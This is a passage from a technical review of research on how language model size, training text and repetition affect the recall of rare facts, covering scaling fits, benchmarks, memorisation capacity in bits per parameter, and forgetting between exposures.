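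The main analysis covers 16 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters, none of them mixtures of experts. A score q, between 0 and 1, combines how accurate the references are with how relevant they are. The fitted formula is

$$q = \sigma\left(1.48\,\log_{10}P + 0.46\,\log_{10}S - 5.19\right)$$

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Size accounts for 42 per cent of the variation across combinations of model and topic, and the number of publications for a further 18 per cent. Because 1.48 is about 3.2 times 0.46, a tenfold step in parameters makes up for a topic having some 1,600 times fewer publications. The exchange rate is not one between parameters and repetitions of a fact, since further publications on a topic mostly bring new facts.

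Larger models also recalled less famous papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model. This is good evidence about rarity because it concerns which facts each model recalled rather than how many. The test is still generous, because each model could name the papers it recalled best.

The gains from scale do not extend far into rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model tested at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, but 0.43 on rural school dropout, which has 32. *Predictable Confabulations* estimates that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the dropout topic, although the published formula gives closer to 33 trillion. Both figures are far above 405 billion, the size of the largest model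 in the fitted data.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ElephantBench, a benchmark of 1,094 closed-book questions on which published sources disagree. A model gets full marks only if it gives every documented answer. The team tested 32 models, including seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. For each Qwen3.5 size, the table shows the percentage of questions on which the model gave all the documented answers, gave only some, or failed by giving none or adding a wrong one.

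| Qwen3.5 parameters | All answers | Some answers | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 2 | 17 | 81 |
| 4 billion | 10 | 39 | 51 |
| 9 billion | 12 | 46 | 42 |
| 27 billion | 19 | 55 | 25 |
| 35 billion | 21 | 56 | 23 |
| 122 billion | 28 | 57 | 15 |
| 397 billion | 32 | 59 | 9 |

Failures fell by 73 percentage points over 2.3 tenfold increases in model size, or about 32 points per tenfold increase, while the share of complete answers rose by about 13. The failure rate reflects how many subjects a model knows something about, but the share of complete answers also depends on whether the model mentions a second version. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, failed on only 4 per cent of questions but gave complete answers no more often than the largest Qwen3.5.

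The ElephantBench questions are less obscure than Pan and colleagues' term "long-tail" suggests. They took their documents from web text that a quality filter had rejected, and a rejected page can easily be about a famous subject. One question concerns Mother Teresa's date of birth, which sources give as 26 or 27 August 1910. The strongest models failed on only 2 to 3 per cent of the questions. ElephantBench confirms that recall grows with size within one model family, but its questions are not very obscure, so it is weaker evidence about facts that hardly anyone has written down.

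### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model's active size is smaller than its total size because a routing component sends each token to only a few of its many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts. Across 41 such models, Li found that total size predicted recall better than active size did, with an R² of 0.67 versus 0.41.

Those two numbers exaggerate the advantage of total size over active size. As Sturb and LawrenceC point out, most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a predictor that barely varies cannot explain much. It is fairer to compare the errors in predicting each size from a model's score. In the early version of the study, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 for total size and 1.69 for active size, so total size still does better, but not by much.

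A comparison within the Gemma family is clearer. Gemma 4 comes in an ordinary version with 31 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts version with 26 billion, of which about 4 billion are active for each token. In Li's test, the mixture-of-experts model scored 45.2 per cent and the 31-billion model 47.0, while the ordinary Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters scored 33.0. In the ElephantBench results, the mixture-of-experts model gave complete answers slightly more often than the 31-billion model (14 against 12 per cent) and five times as often as the small Gemma 4 E4B. If the number of active parameters determined recall, the 26-billion model should have scored close to the 4-billion ones.

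Studies disagree on whether a mixture-of-experts model recalls as much as an ordinary model of the same total size. Li's fitted lines put mixture-of-experts models 2 to 4 points higher, while *Predictable Confabulations* reports that they fall below the curve for ordinary models. The mixture-of-experts and ordinary models also differ in age, developer and training text, so neither result isolates the effect of the design.

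### Two findings against a size effect

In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) further trained pre-trained models on 46 million Wikidata triples. They gave each model a subject and a relation and checked whether it produced the object. LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters did slightly better overall than the 7-billion version, scoring 82 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the right answer. On separate samples of long-tail and popular facts, the larger model was not significantly better.

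The narrow range of sizes explains part of this. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters is less than a doubling, or about a quarter of a tenfold increase on a log scale. If Li's average gain applied here, the larger model would score about 4 points higher, and random variation could hide much of that in samples of only 663 to 1,000 facts. He and colleagues also compared two sizes of an older model, T5, with about 220 and 770 million parameters. The larger T5 did better on both popular and long-tail facts, with the widest margin on rare relations.

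Differences in spare capacity may explain why size mattered for T5 but hardly for LLaMA-2. At two bits per parameter, a common estimate of capacity, the smaller T5 could store about 10 bits for each of the 46 million triples and the smaller LLaMA-2 about 300. An object such as an architect's name needs more than 10 bits but far fewer than 300, so the smaller LLaMA-2 could have had room for all the triples, and a larger model would then have had little advantage. This argument is rough because both models' parameters already stored a great deal from pre-training.

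The experiment also removed most of what makes a fact rare. He and colleagues called an entity long-tail if it was among the 15 per cent that occur least often in the database. But each triple was one training example, whether its subject was famous or obscure, and the training procedure returned more often to triples that were hard for a model. In ordinary pre-training, an obscure fact may appear a handful of times among trillions of tokens. The LLaMA-2 result is therefore weak evidence about how model size affects recall of rare facts from web text. When the team then tested the models on PopQA, the set of questions about facts from Wikidata, the larger models again recalled more.

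Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, makes the much stronger claim that two older model families, OPT and Pythia, gain very little on knowledge-intensive work beyond one or two billion parameters. Marín tested models from 70 million to 30 billion parameters. On 250 mathematics questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy stayed between 19 and 20 per cent at every size. The models' prediction error on the same questions fell by 31 per cent, and their accuracy on arithmetic rose from 2 to 31 per cent.

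The main problem is what the test measures. College mathematics and abstract algebra require a model to work out an answer, and an answer that can be worked out is not a fact in the sense used here. A model could store every founding year in Wikidata and still fail. The range of sizes is wide enough here, and age does not explain the result either, because BLOOM and GPT-Neo date from the same period and Kandpal and colleagues found that both families' accuracy on rare questions rose steadily with size.

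The scores are also odd. All the OPT models scored between 19.2 and 20.4 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. If seven models guessed independently on 250 questions, their scores would be more spread out. The scores would cluster like this if most of the models kept choosing the same letter, and they would then measure only how often that letter was correct. In a later experiment in the same paper, two of the OPT models scored 50 and 44 per cent on MMLU before any intervention. All the MMLU scores in that experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a sample of 16 questions. Marín notes that the experiments date from January 2024 and that current models are considerably more complex. The study shows that a model with lower prediction error does not necessarily answer more multiple-choice questions correctly, but it is not evidence about how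 well models recall rare facts.

### More text, or newer models, at a fixed size

Larger models usually train on more text, so comparisons across model sizes attribute some of the text's effect to parameter count. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) held size roughly constant and varied the amount of text, using eight model designs of about 125 million parameters, each trained once on 10 million words and once on 100 million.

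Their test measures how well models use rare words. The researchers had a language model write sentences around words that occur anywhere from once to more than 512 times in the training text. They then swapped words between sentences to make incorrect versions, changing "The cat is sleeping on the mat" to "The boat is sleeping on the mat", for example. The tested model is right when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing yields 50 per cent.

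The models trained on more text handled rare words better. Accuracy fell by 21 points from the most common words to the rarest for the models trained on 10 million words, and by 16 points for those trained on 100 million. The researchers compared words that occur equally often in the two sets of text. A word that occurs four times is therefore ten times rarer, relative to the other words, in the larger set, but the models trained on that set still learned it better. The researchers suggest that more text teaches a model to make better use of context, which helps it learn a word from a few examples.

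That explanation may not apply to facts. A model can partly infer how an unfamiliar noun behaves from its spelling and from grammar, but it can't infer a founding year that way. The two groups of models were also tested on different words, because the researchers built each group's test from that group's training text. Algayres and colleagues leave open how training text and model size interact.

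The closest evidence on this point for facts is Li's analysis of release dates. Newer models have generally trained on more text, and with better methods, than older models of the same size, so they should score higher if those changes improved factual recall. Li tested this on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 by adding the release month to the formula for size. The month added 0.13 points to the score, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

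Li compared this with the proposed Densing Law, under which capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If the law held on this test, scores would rise by 1.3 points a month, ten times the gain Li found. Models of the same size did make large gains on reasoning tests. Scores rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 0.6 on MMLU. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, the gain was only 0.03 points a month, though developers had published scores for just ten of the models.

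The release-date result is the most robust part of the study. Sturb and LawrenceC, who rejected the estimates for closed models, tested it by allowing for differences between developers and model families, removing the landmarks and changing the scoring. The monthly gain stayed within 0.4 points of zero each time. The ElephantBench results fit this pattern, since the newer Qwen3.6 models with 27 and 35 billion parameters gave complete answers less often than the Qwen3.5 models of the same sizes.

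Li's interval still includes a modest improvement. At its upper end, a year of progress would add about 4 points, as much as making the model 1.8 times larger. In some families, newer models also refuse more often, which could hide a gain in what they know.

Differences in the amount of training text may explain the apparent conflict with LongTail-Swap. The small models in that test learned from at most 100 million words, which may have been too little text to fill their parameters. The models in Li's comparison trained on up to trillions of tokens, so more text would help them little if their parameters were already close to full.

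## How many facts a model can store

A model's capacity is the most factual information that a model of its size can store. Researchers usually express it in bits per parameter rather than as a number of facts, because some facts contain more information than others.

### The ceiling that counting sets

Simple counting limits capacity before anyone trains a model. A proof in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) compares two numbers. Suppose a model has W parameters and a computer stores each one in b bits. The model then has at most 2^(bW) different settings, and each setting answers a fixed list of questions in one particular way. If the list has K questions with V possible answers each, there are V^K possible answer sheets. A model that can learn any of them needs at least as many settings as there are answer sheets:

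$$2^{bW} \ge V^{K} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W \ge \frac{K\log_2 V}{b}$$

Li estimates that V is about 500 for founding years, so log₂ V is about 9. Developers commonly store parameters in 16 bits, so one parameter could hold at most 16/9 founding years, or slightly fewer than two. Doubling the number of facts doubles the number of parameters needed, whatever the model's design. The argument assumes that no answer helps to predict another, and this independence makes the facts take more parameters to store.

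### Bits per parameter in trained models

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented facts to measure how much trained models store, because nobody knows how many facts real text contains or how many of them a model could guess. They generated up to 20 million fictitious people and randomly gave each one a date of birth, a birthplace, a university, a field of study, an employer and a pronoun. The date has 67,200 possible values and takes 16 bits. The university is one of 300 and takes about eight bits. These attributes total 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. The city where the person works adds no bits because the employer determines it.

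A program turned these facts into short biographies, choosing from 50 sentence templates for each attribute, so the same fact appeared in many wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li then calculated how much the model had stored from the probability it gave to each correct answer. A model that gives the right birth date a probability of 1 is credited with all 16 bits. One that has stored only the year is credited with 7.6 bits, and one that gives every date the same probability is credited with none. They divided the total by the number of parameters to get the bits per parameter.

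Models with between one million and half a billion parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. They learned the data almost perfectly when it contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. After further training on questions about half of the people, the models could also use what they had stored to answer questions about the other half, with a noticeable loss only in models at the limit.

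The training conditions were very favourable because each fact appeared 1,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li call each appearance an exposure, whatever the wording. The table shows their results under other conditions.

| Change | Effect on capacity |
|---|---|
| 100 exposures instead of 1,000 | Falls from about 2 bits per parameter to about 1 |
| Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training | Almost none |
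| Rounding each parameter to 4 bits after training | Falls to about 0.7 |
| Mixture of 32 experts, with 8.8 per cent of parameters active | 1.3 times lower, counting all parameters |
| 100 exposures, with seven eighths of the text about people the model almost never meets again | About 20 times lower than with 100 exposures alone |

The result for mixtures of experts supports the earlier finding that the total number of parameters predicts recall better than the number of active ones. If only active parameters stored facts, capacity would have fallen by a factor of about 11. The rounding results matter to anyone testing a model through a hosting service, because a copy rounded to 4 bits may store fewer facts than the original.

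The last row concerns what Allen-Zhu and Li call junk data, which here was biographies of 100 million other people, each appearing less than once on average. The models learned almost nothing about these people, but the extra text still slowed their learning of the useful facts. It cut capacity twentyfold when the useful facts had 100 exposures each, and threefold when they had 300. Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss at 100 exposures to twofold. When the extra text instead repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people, capacity did not fall at all. Allen-Zhu and Li give the serial number of a random product as an example of useless web content, but a test of commerce knowledge may need to cover that kind of detail.

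### Why the estimates differ

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity using random data instead of facts. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contained 704 bits and had no pattern to learn. To find how much a model had stored, they calculated how many bits were still needed to reconstruct the sequences given its predictions, and subtracted that from the total. As they added sequences, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so numerical precision was not the main limit.

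The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter measures how well a model can continue random sequences, not how well it can answer a question about a person. Morris and colleagues also describe it as a lower bound, since training may not find the best possible parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated their random-data test on a different series of small models and reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter, less than a quarter as much. Capacity again rose roughly in proportion to model size, but because the constant differed, no single number applies to every model and training recipe.

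Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used real facts, mostly from a table of ten million companies. It lists details such as founding date, legal representative and registered capital, so it resembles commercial data more than invented biographies do. Each fact was a separate training example, and the wording was the same in training and testing. The team defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could be trained on while still reproducing at least 95 per cent of them exactly.

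At a fixed number of epochs, capacity rose in proportion to model size. Lu and colleagues fitted a line to models with up to 38 million parameters, and the line correctly predicted the capacity of a model eight times larger. These parameter counts exclude the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Capacity also rose with the number of epochs, up to around 1,000, where it levelled off. With fewer than about 35 epochs, the models almost never reached the 95 per cent mark.

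They then trained models on Wikidata facts and extrapolated the line to all 15 billion of its triples, estimating that storing them would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 epochs. The largest model behind this estimate had 308 million parameters outside the embedding table, so the extrapolation is more than 3,000-fold. The estimate works out to about 67 parameters per triple. At 2 bits per parameter, that is over 130 bits, far more than a year or a country needs. Capacity levelled off only well after 100 epochs, so the 1,000 billion figure reflects limited training as well as the limits of the model.

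### The claim of exponential growth

In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies trained their models too little and tuned them too loosely. They report that the number of facts a model can memorise grows exponentially with its width (also called dimension), the length of the list of numbers that represents each token.

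The team trained very small transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. These had one layer and were at most a few dozen numbers wide. The facts were random triples, with a separate token for every entity and relation. Given a subject and one of three relations, the model had to name the object. Every training step covered the whole set of facts, for up to 40,000 exposures each, and the team searched for good training settings at each size. They then recorded the smallest width at which a model got every fact right. It rose from about 3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920, and the fitted curve was

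$$d = 2.756\,\ln(N + 80.6) - 10.09$$

where d is the width and N the number of facts. For large N, doubling the number of facts requires only about two more units of width.

This is consistent with the counting argument because most of the information must be in the embedding table. The 49,920 facts, with 16,640 possible answers each, contain about 700,000 bits. The widest model had only 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which can hold no more than 148,000 bits even at 32 bits each.

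The embedding table grew with the number of facts because each new entity added a row. At its largest, it had 16,643 rows of 19 numbers, or about 316,000 parameters, which was 99 per cent of the model. Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter and found that the model stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest sets of facts, and the figure seemed to be levelling off. This is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result, although Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40 times as many exposures. Capacity in their experiment therefore grew exponentially with width but roughly in proportion to the total number of parameters.

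Another experiment kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of entities they described. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough because the embedding table was large. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the table was far smaller and could no longer hold the facts, so the model needed a width of 45. By the paper's formula for model size, the number of parameters outside the table rose from 522 to about 25,000, and the model as a whole still stored about 1.8 bits per parameter.

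Large language models are more like the second case. They have a fixed vocabulary and spell most names with several tokens, so a new fact does not add a row to the table. Basareh and colleagues say they did not test whether the logarithmic rule holds for a table of fixed size, and there it can't hold indefinitely. At a width of 100, their curve would give more than 10¹⁷ facts, but a one-layer model of that width has only about 120,000 parameters outside the table.

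The evidence for an exponential rule comes from the experiment's larger fact sets. Up to 6,240 facts, a power law also fitted the data acceptably, and the statistical test ruled it out only when larger sets were included. Adding layers helped less than adding width. At a width of 8, a model with 16 layers memorised about 4,850 facts, compared with 730 for one layer. The deeper models used most of their training budget, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap between adding layers and adding width.

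The study is more convincing about the effect of training. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters outside the table grew faster than the number of facts. Models also needed just as much width when one fact implied another, as when two people are siblings. With a fuller hyperparameter search, the models needed less width for such data. Lu and colleagues had found that models stored a company fact and its reverse as if they were unrelated, and treated this as a weakness of language models in general. Their training method may explain part of this weakness, but the two studies' set-ups differ too much to be sure.

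### What an eight-billion-parameter model could hold

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits. If each founding year takes nine bits, that is enough for roughly 1.8 billion of them, provided the model stored nothing else. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of capacity.

| Source of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Founding years in 8 billion parameters |
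|---|---|---|
| Random sequences (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 3.2 billion |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 1.8 billion |
| Biographies, 100 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 0.9 billion |
| Biographies, 100 exposures among junk (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 0.05 | 44 million |

All of these figures extrapolate from models of at most half a billion parameters to one at least sixteen times larger. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded from a similar calculation that a 7-billion-parameter model could store more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined, which total about 20 billion words. That assumes these words contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge each, which they believe but did not measure.

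Real models of this size fall far short of these figures. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, for example, answered only 24 per cent of the questions in the fourth of Li's seven tiers. This is partly because a model also needs its parameters for other things. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that language and reasoning compete with arbitrary facts for the same space and take precedence because they reduce the training error more. Lu and colleagues found that their models memorised fewer company facts when they were also trained to classify product reviews or judge whether one sentence follows from another.

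The training text also contains far more information than a model can store. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, it has one bit of capacity for about every 900 tokens. In their experiments on real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more text, the models stored less about each passage and relied more on general patterns.

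Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) show in *Cram Less to Fit More* that whenever the facts in the training data contain more information than a model can store, its accuracy falls below what its capacity would allow. The shortfall is larger when some facts are much more frequent than others, as they are on the web. Ye and colleagues suggest selecting the training data so that it contains fewer facts. Most rare facts also get far fewer than 100 exposures, fewer than in any of the biography experiments.

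Capacity is therefore only an upper limit on what a model knows. For example, a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters couldn't store all 15 billion of Wikidata's triples at nine bits each, because they would need 135 billion bits and the parameters contain only 128 billion. But an evaluator can't determine from capacity whether the model knows the founding year of a particular museum, or even what share of such years it knows.

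### Why accuracy rises with the logarithm of size

If capacity is proportional to size, a model with ten times the parameters can hold ten times as many facts. But a tenfold increase in parameters adds only about 16 percentage points to Li's average score. Both can be true because the score depends on which facts the test covers.

Take a billion facts ranked from most to least frequent. Suppose a small model stores exactly the top million and a model ten times larger stores exactly the top 10 million. The table gives their scores on tests with different ways of choosing questions.

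| How the test chooses questions | Small model | Large model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the logarithm of rank | 67% | 78% | 11 |
| In proportion to mentions, under Zipf's law | 68% | 78% | 11 |
| Evenly over all facts | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 |
| Only from the top 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Only from ranks 1 million to 10 million | 0% | 100% | 100 |

A test spread evenly over the logarithm of rank has the same number of questions about ranks 1 to 10, ranks 10 to 100, and so on through nine bands up to a billion. The small model stores all the facts in the first six bands, and the large one stores all those in the first seven. Each tenfold increase in size adds one band, or 11 percentage points, so accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of size even though the number of stored facts grows tenfold.

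Choosing questions in proportion to how often the facts appear gives almost the same result, because under Zipf's law each band has about the same number of mentions. Li explains the logarithmic trend by a frequency cutoff of this kind, but the argument holds for counts of mentions, not counts of facts. On a test that draws evenly from all billion facts, both models appear to know almost nothing, and the gain is less than one point.

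Real models have no sharp rank cutoff between the facts they know and the facts they don't. In the theory in *Predictable Confabulations*, recall depends on how strong a fact's signal is relative to interference from other facts. The signal strengthens with the fact's frequency, and the interference weakens as the model grows. With the simplest values for the theory's exponents, and frequencies measured from a database of scholarly topics, a model with ten times the parameters would recall only about two and a half times as many facts. On the test spread evenly over the logarithm of rank, that would reduce the gain from 11 points to about 4.5. The researchers present these exponent values as a reference point, since their data can't separate the exponents.

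A gain in points is thus a poor guide to how much more a larger model knows. Allen-Zhu and Li raise this problem using a benchmark of world knowledge on which LLaMA scored 48.9 per cent with 7 billion parameters and 63.6 per cent with 70 billion. The larger model gave 30 per cent more correct answers, but that does not mean it stored only 30 per cent more facts. In the example above, the large model has stored ten times as many facts but gives only about 17 per cent more correct answers on the test spread evenly over the logarithm of rank.

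## Repetition, and why frequent material displaces rare facts

Liu and colleagues attributed larger models' better scores on their shopping test to repeated exposure to rare concepts. Repetition helps a model store a fact, but models in one family usually train on the same text. The larger ones therefore get no more exposure to a rare fact than the smaller ones, yet they recall more. Something else must explain much of the size effect, and the best-supported candidate is interference. Training on frequent material changes the same parameters that hold what the model learned from rare material, so the model loses the rare material.

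### How much text models of different sizes train on

Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare questions rose steadily with model size in the BLOOM family. *BLOOM* (2022) describes the training text, ROOTS, as 1.61 terabytes in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. According to *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), the versions from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters all trained on 350 billion tokens of it. A fact that occurs five times in those tokens therefore appeared equally often in training for the smallest and largest of these models, although the largest has almost thirteen times as many parameters. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) likewise reports that the whole Llama 3.1 family trained on one corpus of about 15 trillion tokens.

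The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen2 family, with half a billion parameters, trained on 12 trillion tokens, while the larger models trained on 7 trillion. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the developers got the larger dataset by relaxing their quality threshold. It brought no significant improvement, so they trained the bigger models on the smaller dataset to save money. If larger models remembered more rare facts because they saw them more often in training, the smallest Qwen2 model would have the advantage.

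The amount of training text grows between model generations. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, 40 per cent more than its predecessor. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the developers also over-sampled the most factual sources to increase the model's knowledge. Llama 3.1 was trained on more than seven times as much text as Llama 2, and Qwen2 on more than twice as much as Qwen1.5.

More text doesn't always mean more repetitions of a given fact, because developers remove duplicates. For Llama 3.1, they deleted repeated web addresses, documents and lines. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes other projects that cut every repeated run of 50 or more tokens, or dropped near-duplicate documents. So if a hundred shops reprint a manufacturer's product description, the model may train on it only a few times.

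A larger corpus can also dilute a fact. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted biographies, quiz questions, book passages and other texts into web text, randomly choosing whether each appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For the same number of copies, the 8-billion model memorised almost every kind of inserted text less well when the corpus was five times larger. Extra text therefore helps with a rare fact only if it mentions the fact often enough to make up for the dilution. Li's comparison of release dates is consistent with this, since open models of a given size barely improved at recalling facts between 2023 and 2026, although newer models generally train on more text.

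The same experiment gives the most direct evidence that larger models memorise more at equal repetition. Given the same inserted texts, number of copies and 500 billion training tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter model on every task, and its memorisation became measurable at fewer copies. Because Wei and colleagues assigned the copies at random, differences in text difficulty or number of exposures cannot explain the gap.

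### What repetition adds

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues made early measurements of memorization in GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text. They gave each model the start of a passage from the Pile and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The share of passages copied rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of times a passage occurred in the Pile. It also rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. To rule out good guessing as the explanation, they gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent, against 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

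The 19 points come from a sample that deliberately contained many heavily repeated passages. On a random sample of the Pile, with passages 1,000 tokens long, the share was 4 per cent for the smallest model and 7 per cent for the largest. The models rarely copied text that occurred only a few times. More copies also do not always make a passage easier to reproduce. In a separate test on Google's T5 models, passages repeated about 140 times were easier to reproduce than passages repeated about 180 times, because most of the first group consisted of blank space. Since the test counts only exact wording, it shows little about whether a model can restate a fact in different words.

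In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked individual facts through training. They continued training partly trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the original text, using about 4 million tokens per step. At some steps they added passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, 100 steps apart, some ten times in different wordings, and some only once. After every step, they measured the probability that the model gave to the correct final words of sentences about the passages. Some sentences came straight from a passage, some reworded it, and some combined several of its statements.

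The probability jumped after each exposure, then declined until the next one added to whatever was left. A model therefore learns a fact through many small gains, with a loss after each. The gain per exposure was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter model, but it was about the same after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of training.

The losses follow a simple rule. If R is the share of the total gain that remains, then between t₁ and t₂ steps after the last exposure it changes by

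$$\Delta R \approx -a\,\log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

For the 7-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens, a was 0.25 on the original sentences when the copies were identical and 0.21 when the wording varied. Each tenfold increase in the time since the last exposure removed another quarter of the gain in the first case and about a fifth in the second. Extending the line to R = 0 gives the point at which none of the gain would remain, and the table lists these points in billions of training tokens.

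| Model and form of repetition | Original sentence | Reworded sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, identical copies | 105 | 95 |
| 7 billion parameters, varied wording | 234 | 87 |
| 1 billion parameters, identical copies | 40 | 39 |
| 1 billion parameters, varied wording | 13 | 22 |

On the reworded sentences, which come closer to testing recall of a fact, the larger model would keep some of the gain for two to four times as long as the smaller one. Chang and colleagues infer that facts have a learnability threshold, a maximum spacing between exposures beyond which each gain disappears before the next arrives and longer training does not help. Based on the figures for reworded sentences, a fact spread evenly through 15 trillion tokens would need roughly 170 mentions to meet the larger model's threshold and 680 to meet the smaller model's.

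These counts are only illustrative. The team followed the models for about 1,500 steps after the last exposure, or 6 billion tokens, so every figure in the table is extrapolated well beyond the data. The threshold also depends on the training recipe. With batches sixteen times smaller, the 7-billion-parameter model's figure for identical copies and reworded sentences fell from 95 billion tokens to about 3 billion. The team also measured probabilities, not whether the models would have answered correctly when asked.

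A separate experiment by Wei and colleagues supports the general picture. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and inserted their texts only during the first quarter. After another 75 billion tokens of other text, the model had not memorised them. That gap is longer than any of the four extrapolated figures for a model of this size allows. Inserting the texts only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them over the whole run.

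### Identical copies and varied wording

In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, identical copies at first raised the probability of the right words more than varied wordings did, even for sentences that reworded the passage. But the 7-billion-parameter model lost the gains from identical copies faster, and about 1,000 steps after the last exposure the gains from both forms of repetition were similar. The researchers also expect closely spaced copies to favour reproducing the passage over restating it, which they suggest is one reason removing duplicates improves models.

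Varied wording helps only modestly, and not in every case. At the same stage of training, the 1-billion-parameter model forgot varied wordings slightly faster than identical copies. Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on reworded biographies and asked it for a person's details given only the name. When the biographies occurred many times, this model answered better than one trained on identical copies. But training on reworded quiz questions did not teach their model the answers to the originals. Varied text seems to help most when the test question differs from the training text, as it usually does when a shopper asks about a product.

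### Why small models lose rare material

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that repetition cannot fully replace size. They start from the usual split of prediction error into one part due to limited parameters and another due to limited training. Unlimited text removes only the second part, so a small model's error has a minimum, and a sufficiently larger model can get below it.

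To find out what the small model fails to learn, Huang and colleagues built a toy system that learns 32 simple prediction tasks at once. The network must squeeze every input into N numbers, its width, and then uses a separate output layer for each task. A task consists of several features, and the importance of a feature is how much of the task's error disappears once the network has learned it. The team proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility:

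$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

Here π_k is the frequency of task k and λ_{k,j} is the importance of its j-th feature. In a two-task example, the common task makes up 85 per cent of the training set and the rare one 15 per cent. For both tasks, the importance of successive features falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

| Feature | Frequency × importance | Utility | Smallest width that keeps it |
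|---|---|---|---|
| Common task, first | 0.85 × 1 | 0.850 | 1 |
| Common task, second | 0.85 × 1/4 | 0.213 | 2 |
| Rare task, first | 0.15 × 1 | 0.150 | 3 |
| Common task, third | 0.85 × 1/9 | 0.094 | 4 |
| Common task, fourth | 0.85 × 1/16 | 0.053 | 5 |
| Rare task, second | 0.15 × 1/4 | 0.038 | 6 |

A network of width 2 learns nothing of the rare task, even though it could learn much of it if trained on that task alone. It uses its full width for the common task because that reduces total error more. Huang and colleagues' networks, trained on all 32 tasks, followed the predicted order, and training them up to ten times longer did not improve them.

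The ranking explains what a small network ends up with, but not how a wide one manages to learn from examples that arrive so seldom. For that, the team looked at the gradient, the set of small changes that a batch of examples makes to the parameters. The common tasks change the shared parameters only to the extent that the network still makes errors on them. Huang and colleagues proved a bound on the size of these changes, G_F:

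$$\|G_F\| \le 2\sqrt{\lambda_1\,\delta_F}$$

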